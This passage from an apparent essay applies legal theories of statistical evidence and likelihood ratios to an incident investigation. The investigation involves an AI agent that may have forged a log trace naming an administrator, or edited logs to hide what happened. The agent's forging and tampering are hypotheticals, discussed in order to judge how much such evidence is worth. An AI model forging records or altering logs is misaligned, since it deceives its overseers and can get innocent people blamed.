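Kaplow's theory fits developers better than it fits agents, since developers pay the fines. It also doesn't help the operator decide what to do next. Kaplan's comparison of the two errors is still the better guide for that, as long as the operator remembers that other people will see how it decides.

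### Blame based on base rates alone

Even a probability above the threshold may not be enough for blame. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus injures someone at night, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses on that road. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that a verdict against the company would seem to minimise the risk of error. Yet under the rule from the American case *Smith*, the victim recovers nothing.

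Stefaniak and Urbaniak also discuss the gatecrasher paradox, which makes the problem starker. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher, so on the balance of probabilities the organiser could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

The payment investigators could easily do something similar. In the example that gave each kind of suspect its own invented rate, the intruder's prior alone was 82%, slightly above the Blue Bus company's share. In another example, which split suspicion equally and counted each of 50 copies as a suspect, the copies had a combined prior of 93%, above the threshold for a criminal conviction. Neither figure uses any evidence about who did what that night.

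Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that a verdict needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. Testimony from a witness who saw a blue bus has this connection, because the bus caused what the witness saw, but the bus company's share of the traffic doesn't, since it would be the same whichever bus hit the victim.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explained the difference through sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the defendant been innocent. They doubted that courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, but gave a practical reason to care about it that fits the payment case well. If courts blame people on base rates, staying innocent does nothing to protect them. A developer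 that knew it would be held liable according to its market share would have no reason to make its own model safer than anyone else's.

Likelihood ratios give a simple way to apply this idea. The Blue Bus company's 80% share of the traffic belongs in the prior, and has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about who was driving that night. Kaplow (2024) discusses rules under which a court would accept a claim only if the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value. Such a rule would reject the case against the bus company however large its share. Used alone, the rule would also ignore good information about base rates, so it seems better to require both a high probability of guilt and a high likelihood ratio before assigning blame.

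A record that a suspect could rewrite may fail the same test. The trace against the administrator named her key and her workstation, so it seemed specific to her. But if the agent would always have forged that trace, investigators would have found it even if she was innocent. If the agent would forge it only 30% of the time, the trace is still somewhat sensitive to her guilt, so its likelihood ratio remained 2.7.

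The problem also applies to evidence that clears a suspect. If the agent could have freely edited the log, a clean log may be no better as evidence of what happened that night than the bus company's share of the traffic.

The operator can still suspend the agent on base rates. Carmakers recall every car of a model when a few have faulty brakes, without showing that any particular car is faulty. But to blame the administrator, investigators need evidence that would have been different if she were innocent, such as a camera recording of her typing at 02:14 that the agent could not have altered.
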